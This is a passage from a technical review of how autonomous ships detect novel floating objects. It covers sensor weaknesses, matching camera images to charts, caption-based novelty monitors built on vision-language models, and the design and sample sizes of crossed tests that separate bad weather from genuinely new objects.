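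The night labels may make these sensors look slightly better than they are, because annotators drew the labels on thermal images using lidar points as a guide. The method also depends on careful training. Kiefer and colleagues report that in the 2026 contest on these images, two of the three entrants scored only 37.6 over all classes at night, about the same as the network with colour alone.

There is some evidence that the training also helps in fog, where it raised the score from 47.2 to 56.7 on computer-generated road scenes with several sensors. But MULTIAQUA puts every floating thing in one obstacle class and has no test for new kinds of object. A network that learned to detect boats by their warm engines and cabins could still miss a cold container.

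### Which conditions defeat each sensor?

Liu and colleagues compare the main ship sensors and list what interferes with each. Ships use AIS, the automatic identification system, to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio. The last column below is based on how each sensor works, not on tests with novel objects.

| Sensor | What interferes with it | New objects it is likely to miss |
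|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Darkness, haze, rain, snow, glare | Low or dark objects that resemble the water |
| Thermal camera | Hot backgrounds, heavy rain | Objects at the sea's temperature, such as a soaked log |
| Lidar | Rain, snow, haze, strong light, reflections from water | Objects awash, or beyond its short range |
| Marine radar | Echoes from waves, rain, other radars | Low, wooden or plastic objects |
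| Millimetre-wave radar, as used in cars | Heavy rain, other radars | Weak reflectors, or anything beyond its short range |
| AIS | Radio interference, false signals, transmitters switched off | Anything without a transmitter |

Nearly every sensor in the table could miss a low wooden object at sea temperature, such as a waterlogged tree trunk. A steel container floating high in the water should return a strong radar echo, but the same container just below the surface might return none.

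Bovcon and colleagues cite an earlier project whose radar had difficulty with small obstacles closer than 200 metres. Lidar gives much finer detail at short range, but *Near-Range Environmental Perception for Inland Waterway Vessels* (2024) notes its limits in heavy rain, fog and snow. Automotive radar can work in difficult weather, but it returns far fewer points than lidar, so it may detect an object without revealing its shape.

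Radar also cannot separate objects that are close together. With a bearing resolution of 1°, it merges two objects that are both 1 km away and less than about 17 metres apart. A container drifting beside a buoy could therefore look like part of the buoy.

AIS is the only sensor in the table that directly reports what an object is. If a grey smudge in fog lies where a fishing boat is broadcasting its position, the monitor can treat it as a familiar boat and avoid a false alarm. A smudge without an AIS signal is not necessarily a new kind of object, because many small craft carry no transmitter and some vessels switch theirs off.

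### Matching the image to a chart

A chart can also identify fixed objects. When a ship approaches an unfamiliar coast, its cameras record structures that were not in the training images, but the chart may already mark them. A charted beacon or pier need not count as new just because it looks unfamiliar.

*Real-Time Fusion of Visual and Chart Data for Enhanced Maritime Vision* (Kreis and Kiefer, 2025) describes a system that matches buoys and other navigational marks in the camera image to a chart. It uses the ship's position and heading to select charted marks that could be in view. It gives a network the distance and bearing of each one, and the network returns a box in the image and the probability that the mark is visible. On one test video, the best version had an F1 score of 89, compared with 53 for a simpler method. The simpler method drew a line from the camera through the bottom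 of each detected buoy to the sea surface, then matched the resulting position to the chart.

The simpler method is very sensitive to the camera's angle. With the camera from the earlier example of pasted containers, the waterline of a buoy 1 km away lies about 17 pixels below the horizon. A pitch error of 0.25° shifts it by 7 pixels, so the buoy would appear about 700 metres or 1.8 km away, depending on the direction of the error.

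An error in the ship's position, or in a mark's charted position, has a different effect. The table shows how far each error moves the mark's expected position sideways in the same camera's image.

| Distance to the mark | 10-metre sideways error in position | 1° error in heading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 166 pixels | 29 pixels |
| 500 m | 33 pixels | 29 pixels |
| 2 km | 8 pixels | 29 pixels |

Position errors therefore matter most at close range. Kreis and Kiefer found that all their methods had difficulty matching misplotted marks, especially nearby ones.

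More recent systems learn to correct for the ship's motion. In *Improved Vision-to-Chart Buoy Association with Learned World-to-Image Projection*, Carrillo-Perez (2026) trained a small network to predict where a buoy should meet the water in the image, using the buoy's charted distance and bearing and the ship's pitch, roll and heading. The median error was 18.4 pixels in images 960 pixels wide, but a tenth of the errors exceeded 59 pixels. The method may be less reliable in rough seas, when waves and spray hide the base of the buoy.

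This system came second in the 2026 contest that Kiefer and colleagues describe. It found 76% of the buoys, and 86% of its detections were correct. The winner, which looked for each buoy in a region predicted from the chart, found only 69% of the buoys, but 92% of its detections were correct. The predicted positions were probably not the main reason the second-placed system did well. When Carrillo-Perez retrained the organisers' original network under the same conditions, it scored 0.719 on the validation images, compared with 0.746 for the second-placed system.

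A large search area can also cause a new object to be mistaken for a charted one. If the camera had a 60° field of view, an error of 59 pixels would be about 36 metres at a distance of 500 metres. A 12-metre container could easily drift within that area and be matched to the buoy. A chart match should therefore lower an object's novelty score only if the object also looks like the charted one.

### Missing marks and unfamiliar coastlines

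An outdated chart can cause false alarms or missed alerts. If a new wind turbine is missing from the chart, the system may report it as a new object, which is a nuisance, but the crew can still check it. If the chart still shows a buoy that has been removed, the system may mistake another object nearby for the buoy. That is more dangerous because it could suppress an alert.

The matching network cannot find uncharted objects because it returns boxes only for marks on the chart, and its training treated uncharted buoys as background. A ship would therefore need a separate obstacle detector. The system could match some of that detector's boxes to objects on the chart or AIS, then pass the rest to the novelty monitor.

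These tests cover navigational marks, not whole coastlines. Developers could try to project the charted shoreline into the image in the same way, so that an unfamiliar rock or harbour wall at the expected distance would not raise an alert. Bovcon and colleagues mention an older system that used charts near land to estimate the distance to the shore. The tide would complicate projecting the shoreline, because it moves the water's edge and can cover or expose rocks.

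The system must still detect boats in front of the shoreline. With the camera above, the waterline of a boat 500 metres away appears about 25 pixels lower than that of a shore 2 km away. That is enough to separate them on calm water, but large waves or a 1° error in pitch could make them hard to tell apart.

Charts could also help measure visibility. If a beacon 2 km away should be in view but the camera does not detect it, fog may have reduced visibility. Several charted marks at different distances would give a condition monitor some of the known distances it needs, provided that the chart is correct and no ship blocks the view.

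### When two detectors fail together

Suppose a ship carries a camera and a radar, and raises an alert if either detects a container. Suppose also that heavy rain falls 10% of the time and that, in any given weather, one detector failing does not make the other more likely to fail.

| Weather | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heavy rain, 90% of the time | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
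| Heavy rain, 10% of the time | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Overall | 18% | 9.5% | 5% |

A developer who assumed the detectors fail independently would multiply their overall miss rates, 18% and 9.5%, and expect the pair to miss 1.7% of containers. The pair actually misses 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 45%, or about 5%, nearly three times as many. Around nine in ten of these misses happen in heavy rain. The developer therefore needs to measure the detectors together in each condition, because separate averages don't show how often both fail at once.

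Alerting when either detector responds also adds their false alarms. If the camera gives a false alarm in 5% of clear minutes and the radar in 2%, the pair gives one in about 7% of them. Requiring both to agree would reduce this to 0.1%, but the ship would miss 14.5% of containers in clear weather and 95% in heavy rain. A system could require both detectors for minor notices and only one for anything in the ship's path.

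A third sensor helps most if it fails in different conditions from the first two. A thermal camera would be useful at night, but heavy rain also weakens it. If it missed 60% of containers in such rain, the three sensors together would still miss 27%. Of the sensors that Liu and colleagues compare, only AIS is largely unaffected by rain, but it cannot detect a container. A ship would still have to slow down in heavy rain, however many of these sensors it carried.

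## Can vision-language models tell a strange object from strange weather?

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, may be able to tell a strange object from strange weather if it describes the scene correctly. Fog changes almost every pixel in an image of a fishing boat, but the description "a fishing boat ahead" still fits. A monitor can compare the model's description with those of ordinary scenes, so the result depends more on what is in the image than on how it looks.

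### Comparing words instead of images

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) developed this method for robots in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. In one test, a simulated car encountered odd objects, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard or a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. The monitor compared each scene with stored examples of ordinary driving, and the researchers set its threshold to flag 5% of those examples.

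One version of the monitor compared image features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Another compared text embeddings of a list of the objects in view, which are numbers that represent the list's meaning. The researchers then removed all stored examples that came from routes where odd objects appeared, so the monitor had to judge unfamiliar roads.

| What the monitor compared | Known routes: odd scenes caught | Known routes: ordinary scenes flagged | New routes: odd scenes caught | New routes: ordinary scenes flagged |
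|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image features | 86% | 5% | 99% | 57% |
| Text embeddings | 95% | 5% | 96% | 19% |

A new route is a covariate shift, much like a new coast. The text version gave a third as many false alarms there as the image version and caught almost as many odd scenes. This is the best evidence that descriptions help to separate the two kinds of change, but it relied on object lists corrected by hand. With the object detector's own descriptions, accuracy fell from 94% to 70%, because the detector sometimes missed odd objects or reported ones that weren't there. The lists also named only objects, so the test didn't cover descriptions that mention fog.

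### A caption monitor for ship cameras

Christensen and colleagues adapted the method to ship cameras in December 2025, in an appendix to their work on fallback manoeuvres. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, writes one short sentence about the image. Its instructions are to focus on objects and hazards that matter for navigation, and to leave out the ship itself and the people aboard.
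2. A second model turns the sentence into an embedding, e. Sentences with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions.
3. The software compares e with the embeddings of 1,000 captions of ordinary images and finds the closest match.
4. It raises an alert if even the closest match is too different.

The novelty score is

s = 1 − maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

where eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th stored caption. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

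To set the threshold, the researchers scored each stored caption against the other 999, because a caption compared with itself would match perfectly and score 0. They chose the 95th percentile of these scores, which was 0.2375, so the monitor raises an alert when the greatest similarity is below 0.7625.

Suppose GPT-4o writes "Two shipping containers floating ahead in open water", and the closest stored caption is "A cargo ship ahead in open water", with a similarity of, say, 0.70. The score is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so the monitor raises an alert. If the closest match to a caption about a fishing boat has a similarity of 0.90, the score is 0.10 and the monitor raises no alert.

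### What did the test show?

The ordinary images came from ABOShips-PLUS, an improved version of the ABOShips collection. Christensen and colleagues made the anomalies by editing things such as a burning dock, ice sheets and floating containers into images from the same collection. The monitor caught all 10 anomalies and flagged about 4% of 100 other ordinary images. Since the threshold was meant to flag about 5% of ordinary captions, the 4% mainly confirms that the test images resembled the stored ones.

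Ten anomalies are too few to establish a detection rate. For 10 detections out of 10, the 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 100%. A monitor that caught only 69% of such scenes would still catch all ten in about one test in 40. For 4 false alarms out of 100, the interval is roughly 1% to 10%.

The monitor processes one frame every one to two seconds, including the time to query GPT-4o over the internet. At that rate, if it flagged 4% of ordinary frames, it would flag 72 to 144 an hour, although many would probably be consecutive.

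The test had no separate results for familiar and new objects in bad weather, such as a familiar boat in fog and a container in fog, so it does not show that the monitor can tell changed conditions (covariate shift) from new objects (semantic novelty). The study did not cover glare, rain, spray or night. In the trial on the water, the researchers raised the alert by hand, so that trial did not test the monitor.

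### When the caption mentions fog

Fog is a hazard to navigation, so GPT-4o may well mention it, and the mention will change the embedding. As a simplified example, suppose an embedding has just four numbers, for open water, boat, container and fog. The only stored caption describes a fishing boat in clear weather and has the embedding (1, 1, 0, 0). The last column shows the scores after developers add a second caption, which describes a fishing boat but is mostly about fog and has the embedding (1, 1, 0, 2).

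| New caption | Embedding | Score with the clear-weather caption | Score with both captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat, fog mentioned briefly | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Fishing boat, mostly about fog | (1, 1, 0, 2) | 0.42, alert | 0 |
| Container, clear weather | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.50, alert | 0.50, alert |
| Container, fog mentioned briefly | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0.59, alert | 0.29, alert |
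| Container, mostly about fog | (1, 0, 1, 2) | 0.71, alert | 0.17 |

In this example, a brief mention of fog does no harm, but a caption mostly about fog causes a false alarm for the familiar boat. Adding the foggy caption stops the false alarm, but the monitor then misses the container when its caption is also mostly about fog. Real embeddings have far more numbers, which don't correspond to single ideas, so the size of the effect would differ.

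A better fix might be to have the model write one sentence about the conditions and another about the objects, and score only the second. This could still fail in thick fog, where the model might accurately describe a fishing boat as "an unidentified dark shape". If no stored caption uses similar words, the monitor would report a familiar boat as new.

### Objects that never enter the caption

If GPT-4o overlooks a container and writes "Open water with a ferry in the distance", the score will be low, however good the embedding is. GPT-4o is most likely to overlook small and faint objects.

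In the main experiment by Christensen and colleagues, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI described hazards in 40 harbour scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.87 at its highest effort setting but took 59 seconds per image. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. Of the answers about a flag warning of divers, 64% were in the worst quarter of all the models' answers, compared with 30% of those about a person in the water and only 1% of those about fires. The models often mistook the flag or the person for a buoy or clutter.

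Some of these answers gave sensible advice, such as slowing down, without identifying the hazard. An operator could take this to mean that the model had understood the scene.

The fires in this experiment were edited into the images, while the flags and people were real. The researchers suspect that edited scenes may be easier because the hazards stand out more. The ten anomalies in the monitor's test were also edited in, which is another reason to treat its perfect result with caution.

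Models are more likely to miss objects that are farther away. *SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested small vision-language models by asking whether a person was visible in computer-generated scenes, including a ship wharf. For open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy fell from 85% at 5.4 metres to 72% at 23 metres. The accuracy of YOLO11x, a conventional detector, fell from 74% to 50%. These figures overstate how well some of the models can detect people, because most of the images showed a visible person and a model could score well by nearly always answering yes.

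Even the farthest people in that test appeared large by a lookout's standards. At 23 metres, the image had about 44 pixels per metre, so a person 1.7 metres tall was about 74 pixels high. With the ship's camera from the earlier examples, a person would appear that large only within about 40 metres.

Crowded harbours are also difficult because one sentence has to cover everything in view. Sinha and colleagues found that, even with correct object lists, a small embedding model became less accurate as the number of objects grew, while a much larger one stayed about as accurate. So even if the caption includes a container among a dozen boats, the container may have little effect on the score.

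The model may also detect the object but misname it. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes a benchmark for such errors. Its questions are about an odd element in an image, and the wrong answers are those that common sense would suggest. At sea, a model biased toward boats might label a container "a small boat", and the monitor would then find a close match among its ordinary captions. A model that labels foam as a swimmer would cause a false alarm.

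### How well do models understand maritime images?

The broadest maritime test is *MARINER*, which Liao, Chen and colleagues (2026) published in April. It has 16,629 images, 63 vessel categories and scenes with fog, ice, darkness and waves. The researchers tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and several open models. The table compares two of the tested models with human experts, who answered a sample of 500 examples. The first row gives average precision, and the others give the percentage of correct answers.

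| Task | Human experts | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate and name civilian vessels | 87.5 | 9.1 | 48.5 |
| Judge directions and positions | 99.7 | 32.4 | 31.8 |
| Judge weather, sea state and surroundings | 89.1 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| Judge what a vessel is doing, or whether it is in trouble | 92.0 | 86.5 | 83.5 |

The models matched the experts at judging conditions but were far worse at locating vessels. When it only had to name the vessel type, GPT-4.1 was right 83.3% of the time, about the same as the experts. This suggests that a vision-language model could already report usefully on conditions, but that a ship would need another system to locate objects. The caption monitor has the same limitation because it assesses the frame as a whole.

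Liao and colleagues do not split their main results by weather, so these scores can't show how much fog or darkness hurt the models' performance. The researchers also did not test objects outside the list of categories.

A new coast may cause fewer problems than expected. Knoop, Samuelson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Coastal Environments*, tested seven models on over 1,000 images from Oahu, Hawaii. Coastal classes were the hardest to recognise, but renaming them substantially improved the results for several. Classes that also occur inland were not consistently harder to recognise on the coast. Part of the difficulty therefore came from the class names rather than the scenery, which matters for a monitor that compares words.

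### Do newer models see better?

The newest models do better on some visual tasks, though the evidence does not come from maritime images. On the "Real" set of *FlowBench* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94% of questions about spatial relations such as left and right or nearer and farther. People answered 87% correctly, but on a different selection of questions. The low scores for directions and positions in MARINER may therefore be out of date.

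Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result in the same month with *HumanSightBench*, which tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. GPT-6 Astra did best, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three tries, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. Counting is relevant to a lookout because it requires finding every object. The researchers had removed questions that models already answered reliably, so these figures exaggerate how often the models fail on ordinary images.

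In tests on land, vision-language models still perform worse in bad weather. In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that performance fell consistently in real fog, rain, snow and low light on roads, even though the benchmark supplied laser and radar data as well as camera images. Further training that included bad weather reduced the drop. *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026) reports that bad weather also substantially reduced performance when models had to mark the part of an image that answered a question. For ships, Liu and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that scene understanding with these models remains insufficient in restricted visibility, and they call for tests in dense haze, heavy rain and glare at night.

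A ship without a reliable internet connection would also need a model small enough to run on board. *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026) tested several such models on video from a drone and an uncrewed boat in a port. Most gave the same answer about whether vessels were present, but the lightest ones did poorly on fine detail, so they may be the most likely to leave a small container out of the caption.

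## How can one test whether a system separates the two?

A fair test has to show familiar and novel objects in the same conditions. If the testers filmed every novel object in different weather, with a different camera or at a different port from the familiar ones, a monitor that reacts only to those differences will appear to detect novel objects.

Developers can easily build such a test set by accident, because researchers often publish rare objects in separate collections. *Maritime vision datasets for autonomous navigation* (Jungbauer, Huang and Mayer, 2025) compares 25 collections that contain ships and leaves out those mainly of buoys, swimmers or floating waste. Suppose a developer takes familiar ships from SeaShips, whose images come from port surveillance cameras, and novel objects from FloW, which shows waste on lakes and rivers. A monitor could tell the two apart by the background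 alone.

### A miniature example

Suppose one monitor measures only haze, while another responds mainly to an object's shape. The table gives their invented novelty scores for eight images.

| Images | Weather monitor | Object monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Two boats, clear day | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Two containers, clear day | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Two boats, fog | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.5 |
| Two containers, fog | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6 |

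If testers use only images of boats in clear weather and containers in fog, both monitors score every container above every boat and get a perfect AUROC. Adding images of boats in fog and containers in clear weather shows how the monitors differ.

| Comparison | Weather monitor | Object monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy containers against clear boats | 100% | 100% |
| Clear containers against clear boats | 50% | 100% |
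| Foggy containers against foggy boats | 50% | 75% |
| Clear containers against foggy boats | 0% | 100% |

Pooling the test images can hide a monitor's failure to distinguish objects, even when the set includes some images of each kind. Suppose 90% of the containers but only 10% of the boats appear in fog, and a monitor detects fog perfectly but ignores objects. It ranks the container above the boat in the 81% of container–boat pairs where only the container is in fog, and ties the two in the 18% where both are in fog or both are in clear air. Its pooled AUROC is therefore 0.81 + ½ × 0.18, or 90%. Within fog or clear air alone, its AUROC is 50%.

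### The crossed design

A crossed test varies objects and conditions independently, so that it fills all four cells of the grid from the first section. It could work like this:

1. The developers withhold several object classes from training. They remove the images as well as the labels, so that the network does not learn these objects as background.
2. They also withhold some conditions, such as fog, for every class.
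3. The testers film known and withheld objects in every condition, with the same cameras and at similar places and distances.
4. They fix the alert threshold on separate images before the test.
5. They compare novel with familiar objects within one condition at a time, then compare familiar objects across conditions.

The two comparisons in the last step can produce four patterns.

| Novel against familiar, same condition | Familiar in fog against familiar in clear air | Likely explanation |
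|---|---|---|
| High AUROC in every condition | Near 50% | The monitor separates objects from conditions |
| High AUROC in every condition | Far from 50% | It detects objects, but fog shifts its scores, so it may need a separate threshold |
| Near 50% | Far from 50% | It detects weather |
| Near 50% | Near 50% | It detects neither |

Testers should also report false alarms and missed objects for each condition at the fixed threshold. An alert should count as a catch only if it marks the object's position. Otherwise, a monitor that alerts on every foggy frame would be credited with catching every container in fog.

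Large pretrained networks complicate the first step, because their training data probably includes photographs of containers. The test can then show whether the finished system flags objects outside its label list, but not how it would respond to a kind of object absent from all its networks' training data.

### Crossed tests on everyday photographs

In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) built a partly crossed test from ImageNet. They divided its 1,000 classes into 500 familiar and 500 novel, splitting closely related classes between the halves, so that dalmatians were familiar and Great Pyrenees dogs were novel. They then added the same kinds of altered images as the full-spectrum tests, but to both halves.

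Nine detection methods based on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, had AUROCs of 90% to 95% on older tests, which took novel images from other collections. On the split ImageNet classes, their AUROCs fell to between 67% and 81%, partly because the novel classes were more similar to the familiar ones. Adding changed conditions to both halves lowered every method's AUROC by a further 4 to 7 percentage points.

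The same researchers also used photographs from wildlife cameras, where new camera locations resemble a ship's move to a new coast. AUROCs ranged from 58% to 79% on these photographs, but only from 51% to 56% on satellite images from different years. The researchers pooled the conditions when calculating AUROC, so these results don't show how well each method works within a single condition.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a harder test in which all the familiar images had a changed appearance and the novel images were ordinary photographs. At sea, this would mean comparing boats in fog with containers in clear air, so a detector that responded only to weather would score close to 0%. Fourteen existing methods scored between 50% and 69%, with energy at 59%. The paper's own method, which checks whether the parts of an image fit together, scored 80%, but its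 FPR95 was still 56%.

### The "Sorites paradox" study

Long and colleagues used graded changes instead of four cells. To measure semantic and covariate distance separately, they started with CLIP's features, which place images and text in the same space. They wrote descriptions that differed only in the object or only in the style, such as a photograph or a drawing. From these, they trained a matrix W that rearranges the features f:

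f·W = (semantic half, covariate half)

They applied the same matrix to images. For each test image, they measured its distance to the tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K image, once using the semantic halves and once using the covariate halves. They then sorted 11.6 million photographs from the larger ImageNet-21K collection into eight levels of each distance, giving 64 cells.

The separation worked fairly well. CLIP correctly named the objects in ordinary ImageNet photographs 70.1% of the time with all its features, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half.

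The researchers tested eight novelty scores on a ResNet-50 classifier. For each score, they fitted a line to measure how many points AUROC rose or fell with each step up in distance. They repeated the test on generated images in 51 styles, which varied more in appearance than the photographs. The table shows four of the scores.

| Score | Photographs: per semantic level | Photographs: per covariate level | Generated images: per semantic level | Generated images: per covariate level |
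|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

On photographs, most scores responded mainly to the semantic shift. MSP's AUROC rose by about 39 points from the lowest to the highest semantic level and fell by about 14 over the same number of covariate steps, so changes in appearance made novel objects harder to detect. On the generated images, extreme styles instead raised some of the novelty scores, and Mahalanobis distance responded slightly more to style than to content.

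This seems more encouraging than the earlier tests, in which the same scores failed on altered photographs of familiar classes. But Long and colleagues compared their graded images only with ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs and never changed the appearance of the familiar images, a gap that Noda and colleagues also point out. The study therefore provides evidence about whether a system would miss a container in fog, but very little about whether it would raise a false alarm for a fishing boat in fog. Its covariate changes were also mostly in style and image quality rather than weather.

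Some of the 64 cells were almost empty. About a million photographs were at the lowest semantic level, but only 724 of them were in the upper four covariate levels. At the highest semantic level, 62% of the photographs were in those four levels. So even in a large collection, unusual things tend to appear in unusual-looking pictures. Long and colleagues warn that this correlation could bias the evaluation of scores that are sensitive to appearance. They generated 5,000 images for every cell partly to avoid this problem.

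### Can existing maritime datasets fill the grid?

No maritime collection described here fills all four cells with enough separate examples. Liu and colleagues note that most public collections come mainly from clear weather and that few record visibility. The table compares five of the more useful collections.

| Collection | Conditions | Possible withheld objects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRS | Light, fog, rain, glitter, reflections and others | Swimmers, animals, floats, "other" | Very few at night |
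| KOLOMVERSE | Weather, time of day, waves, wind, visibility | Fishnet buoys | No class for drifting debris |
| MASS-LSVD | Clear, overcast, haze, rain, night | Ship types | Only ships have labels |
| WUTDet | Fog, glare, low light, rain | None | One class, "ship" |
| SeePerSea | Day, dusk, night | "Other", such as floating docks and nets | Few other objects, little night |

LaRS has the most varied objects, including 1,044 moving obstacles that Žust and colleagues labelled "other", but only 46 of its 4,006 frames show night. If the "other" objects were spread evenly over the frames, about 12 would appear at night, and these would be of several different kinds. Conditions may also be correlated with cameras, because the researchers recorded many scenes themselves but searched the web for videos of rainy and night-time boat rides. A monitor might therefore react to features of the web videos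 rather than to the darkness. The researchers also picked frames on which an existing network had failed, so error rates on LaRS are higher than they would be on ordinary voyages.

KOLOMVERSE is probably the best dataset to start with. Nanda and colleagues collected video in five bands of visibility, from 100–200 metres to over 2 km, and in three bands of wave height. The dataset contains 273,051 labelled fishnet buoys, which developers could withhold from training and then use as novel objects. Lighthouses and wind farms are less suitable because they stay in one place, so withholding them also withholds a particular stretch of coast. However, the researchers excluded images in which glare or weak light made objects hard to identify, which removed some of the most useful examples for the difficult cells.

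The large ship collections are better for measuring false alarms. In *WUTDet*, Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide 3,380 validation and test images in fog, 900 in glare, 694 in rain and 578 in low light. They labelled every vessel "ship" because they consider the type unimportant for avoiding collisions, and they removed frames without ships. *Inland Waterway Object Detection in Multi-environment* (2025) describes a river collection with 13,886 images in fog and 1,295 in rain. Researchers could use both to test whether a monitor mistakes familiar vessels in bad weather for new objects.

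*MASS-LSVD* (2025) describes 64,263 images taken from one ship on voyages around China. The researchers extracted 576,324 frames, then discarded those without ships and many near-duplicates. This saved labelling work, but it would also have removed any frame showing only a drifting container. The unused video from such projects may therefore be more useful than the published images for finding novel objects.

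Dataset names can also mislead. *SeePerSea* (Jeong, Chadda and colleagues, 2025) sets aside an "open set" of one sequence from each of four locations, chosen for difficulties such as distant kayaks, glare and sunset, not for objects outside the class list. Good results on this set would show that a detector copes with covariate shift, but would not show how it handles novel objects.

Combining collections could fill more cells, but it would often bring back the original problem. Of the 25 collections that Jungbauer and colleagues compared, ten each came from a single area, such as one lake or the surroundings of one city. If the novel objects came from one of these and the familiar objects from another, the test could not separate the effect of a new object from the effect of a new location.

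### Can inserted objects and synthetic fog replace real ones?

Editing images makes a crossed test much easier. Testers can take a clear photograph of open water, insert either a fishing boat or a container, and add fog to both versions. The four images differ only in the object and the fog. Real video can't provide such a match. Waves and floating objects move, so researchers cannot film exactly the same sea scene by day and by night (*MariData*, 2026).

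As in training, the main risk is that the network reacts to the editing. Long and colleagues found that most scores worked better on generated images than on photographs when the objects were similar to familiar ones. They suspect that the classifier picked up patterns left by the image generator. Jungbauer and colleagues excluded purely synthetic collections from their survey because generated images usually don't match real ones well enough.

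Inserting familiar boats into images in the same way as the new objects, as suggested for training, also works as a check. Suppose a system separates inserted containers from real boats with an AUROC of 95%, but also separates inserted boats from real boats with an AUROC of 90%. Most of the apparent success then comes from the insertion, so the fair comparison is between inserted containers and inserted boats.

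Synthetic fog needs a similar check against real fog. If a monitor's scores for familiar boats rise by 0.2 in synthetic fog but 0.6 in real fog of the same visibility, the synthetic test will underestimate how often the monitor raises false alarms. Testers can measure this difference with existing images of ships in real fog. Edited images are a cheap way to find weak monitors early, but testers need real objects in real weather to show that a monitor is ready for use.

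### How many encounters does a test need?

An encounter is one approach to one object. Suppose testers withhold five classes, perhaps containers, logs, paddleboards, life rafts and floating docks. They film each in six conditions: clear daylight, fog, rain, night, sun glare and rough sea. With 60 independent encounters in each of the 30 cells, they need

5 × 6 × 60 = 1,800 encounters.

If the monitor's true miss rate in a cell is p, the chance that it misses nothing in 60 encounters is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which equals 0.05 when p = 4.9%. So if the monitor catches all 60, the testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate in that cell is below about 5%. One miss raises this limit to 7.7%, and three misses raise it to 12.4%.

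Each limit applies to one cell. To have 95% confidence that all 30 limits hold at once, the testers would have to either accept a limit of about 10% per cell or film 125 encounters in each, 3,750 in total. To lower the limit for a single cell to 1%, they would need 299 encounters in that cell without a miss.

Testers should not pool the cells to get a more impressive figure. If the monitor missed 20% of containers in fog and no other objects, it would miss about 12 of the 1,800 objects, an overall miss rate of under 1%, even though it was dangerous in fog.

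The test must also include familiar boats and empty sea in every condition to measure false alarms. If a monitor raises no false alarm in T hours, its false-alarm rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that it raises fewer than one a day therefore takes 72 hours without a false alarm in each condition, or 432 hours for all six.

### Why frames are not encounters

A container in view for one minute gives 60 frames at one frame a second. Scores for neighbouring frames are correlated, so a monitor that misses the container in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If the monitor detected the container in all 60 frames and the testers treated the frames as independent, they would conclude that the miss rate was below 5%. But they have seen only one encounter, and one success only supports an upper bound of 95% on the miss rate.

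A standard formula estimates how many independent frames m similar frames are worth:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same encounter. If an encounter has m = 60 frames and ρ = 0.9, they provide about as much information as 1.1 independent frames.

Large maritime collections are much smaller when counted this way. MODS, a benchmark for small uncrewed boats, has over 80,000 stereo images but only 94 sequences, according to *Quality-Driven and Diversity-Aware Sample Expansion for Robust Marine Obstacle Segmentation* (2025). *MVTD* (2025) describes a collection for tracking boats with 150,058 frames from 182 sequences. If each sequence counted as one encounter, MODS would provide only about three encounters per cell of the 30-cell plan and the tracking collection about six, even if they contained the right objects and weather.

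Jeong and colleagues organise their images more suitably, in 60-second sequences that each cover an event at one place. They keep each sequence entirely within the training, validation or test set, as Žust and colleagues do for LaRS. Otherwise, a network could be tested on a frame almost identical to one it was trained on.

Separate sequences may still not be independent. If a boat passes the same container 60 times in one afternoon, every pass has the same fog and paintwork. Testers should spread the encounters over many days and use several examples of each object. They should also decide in advance what counts as a miss, such as no alert on the object by the time it is 500 metres away.

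The weather will probably determine how long the test takes. The plan calls for 300 encounters in fog, 60 for each class. If a test boat could complete ten encounters a day and one day in 20 were foggy, the fog encounters alone would take about 600 days. A smaller first test, with two withheld classes in clear air and fog, would need only 240 encounters with novel objects. Adding 60 encounters with familiar boats in each condition would bring the total to 360, enough to identify a monitor that detects only weather.
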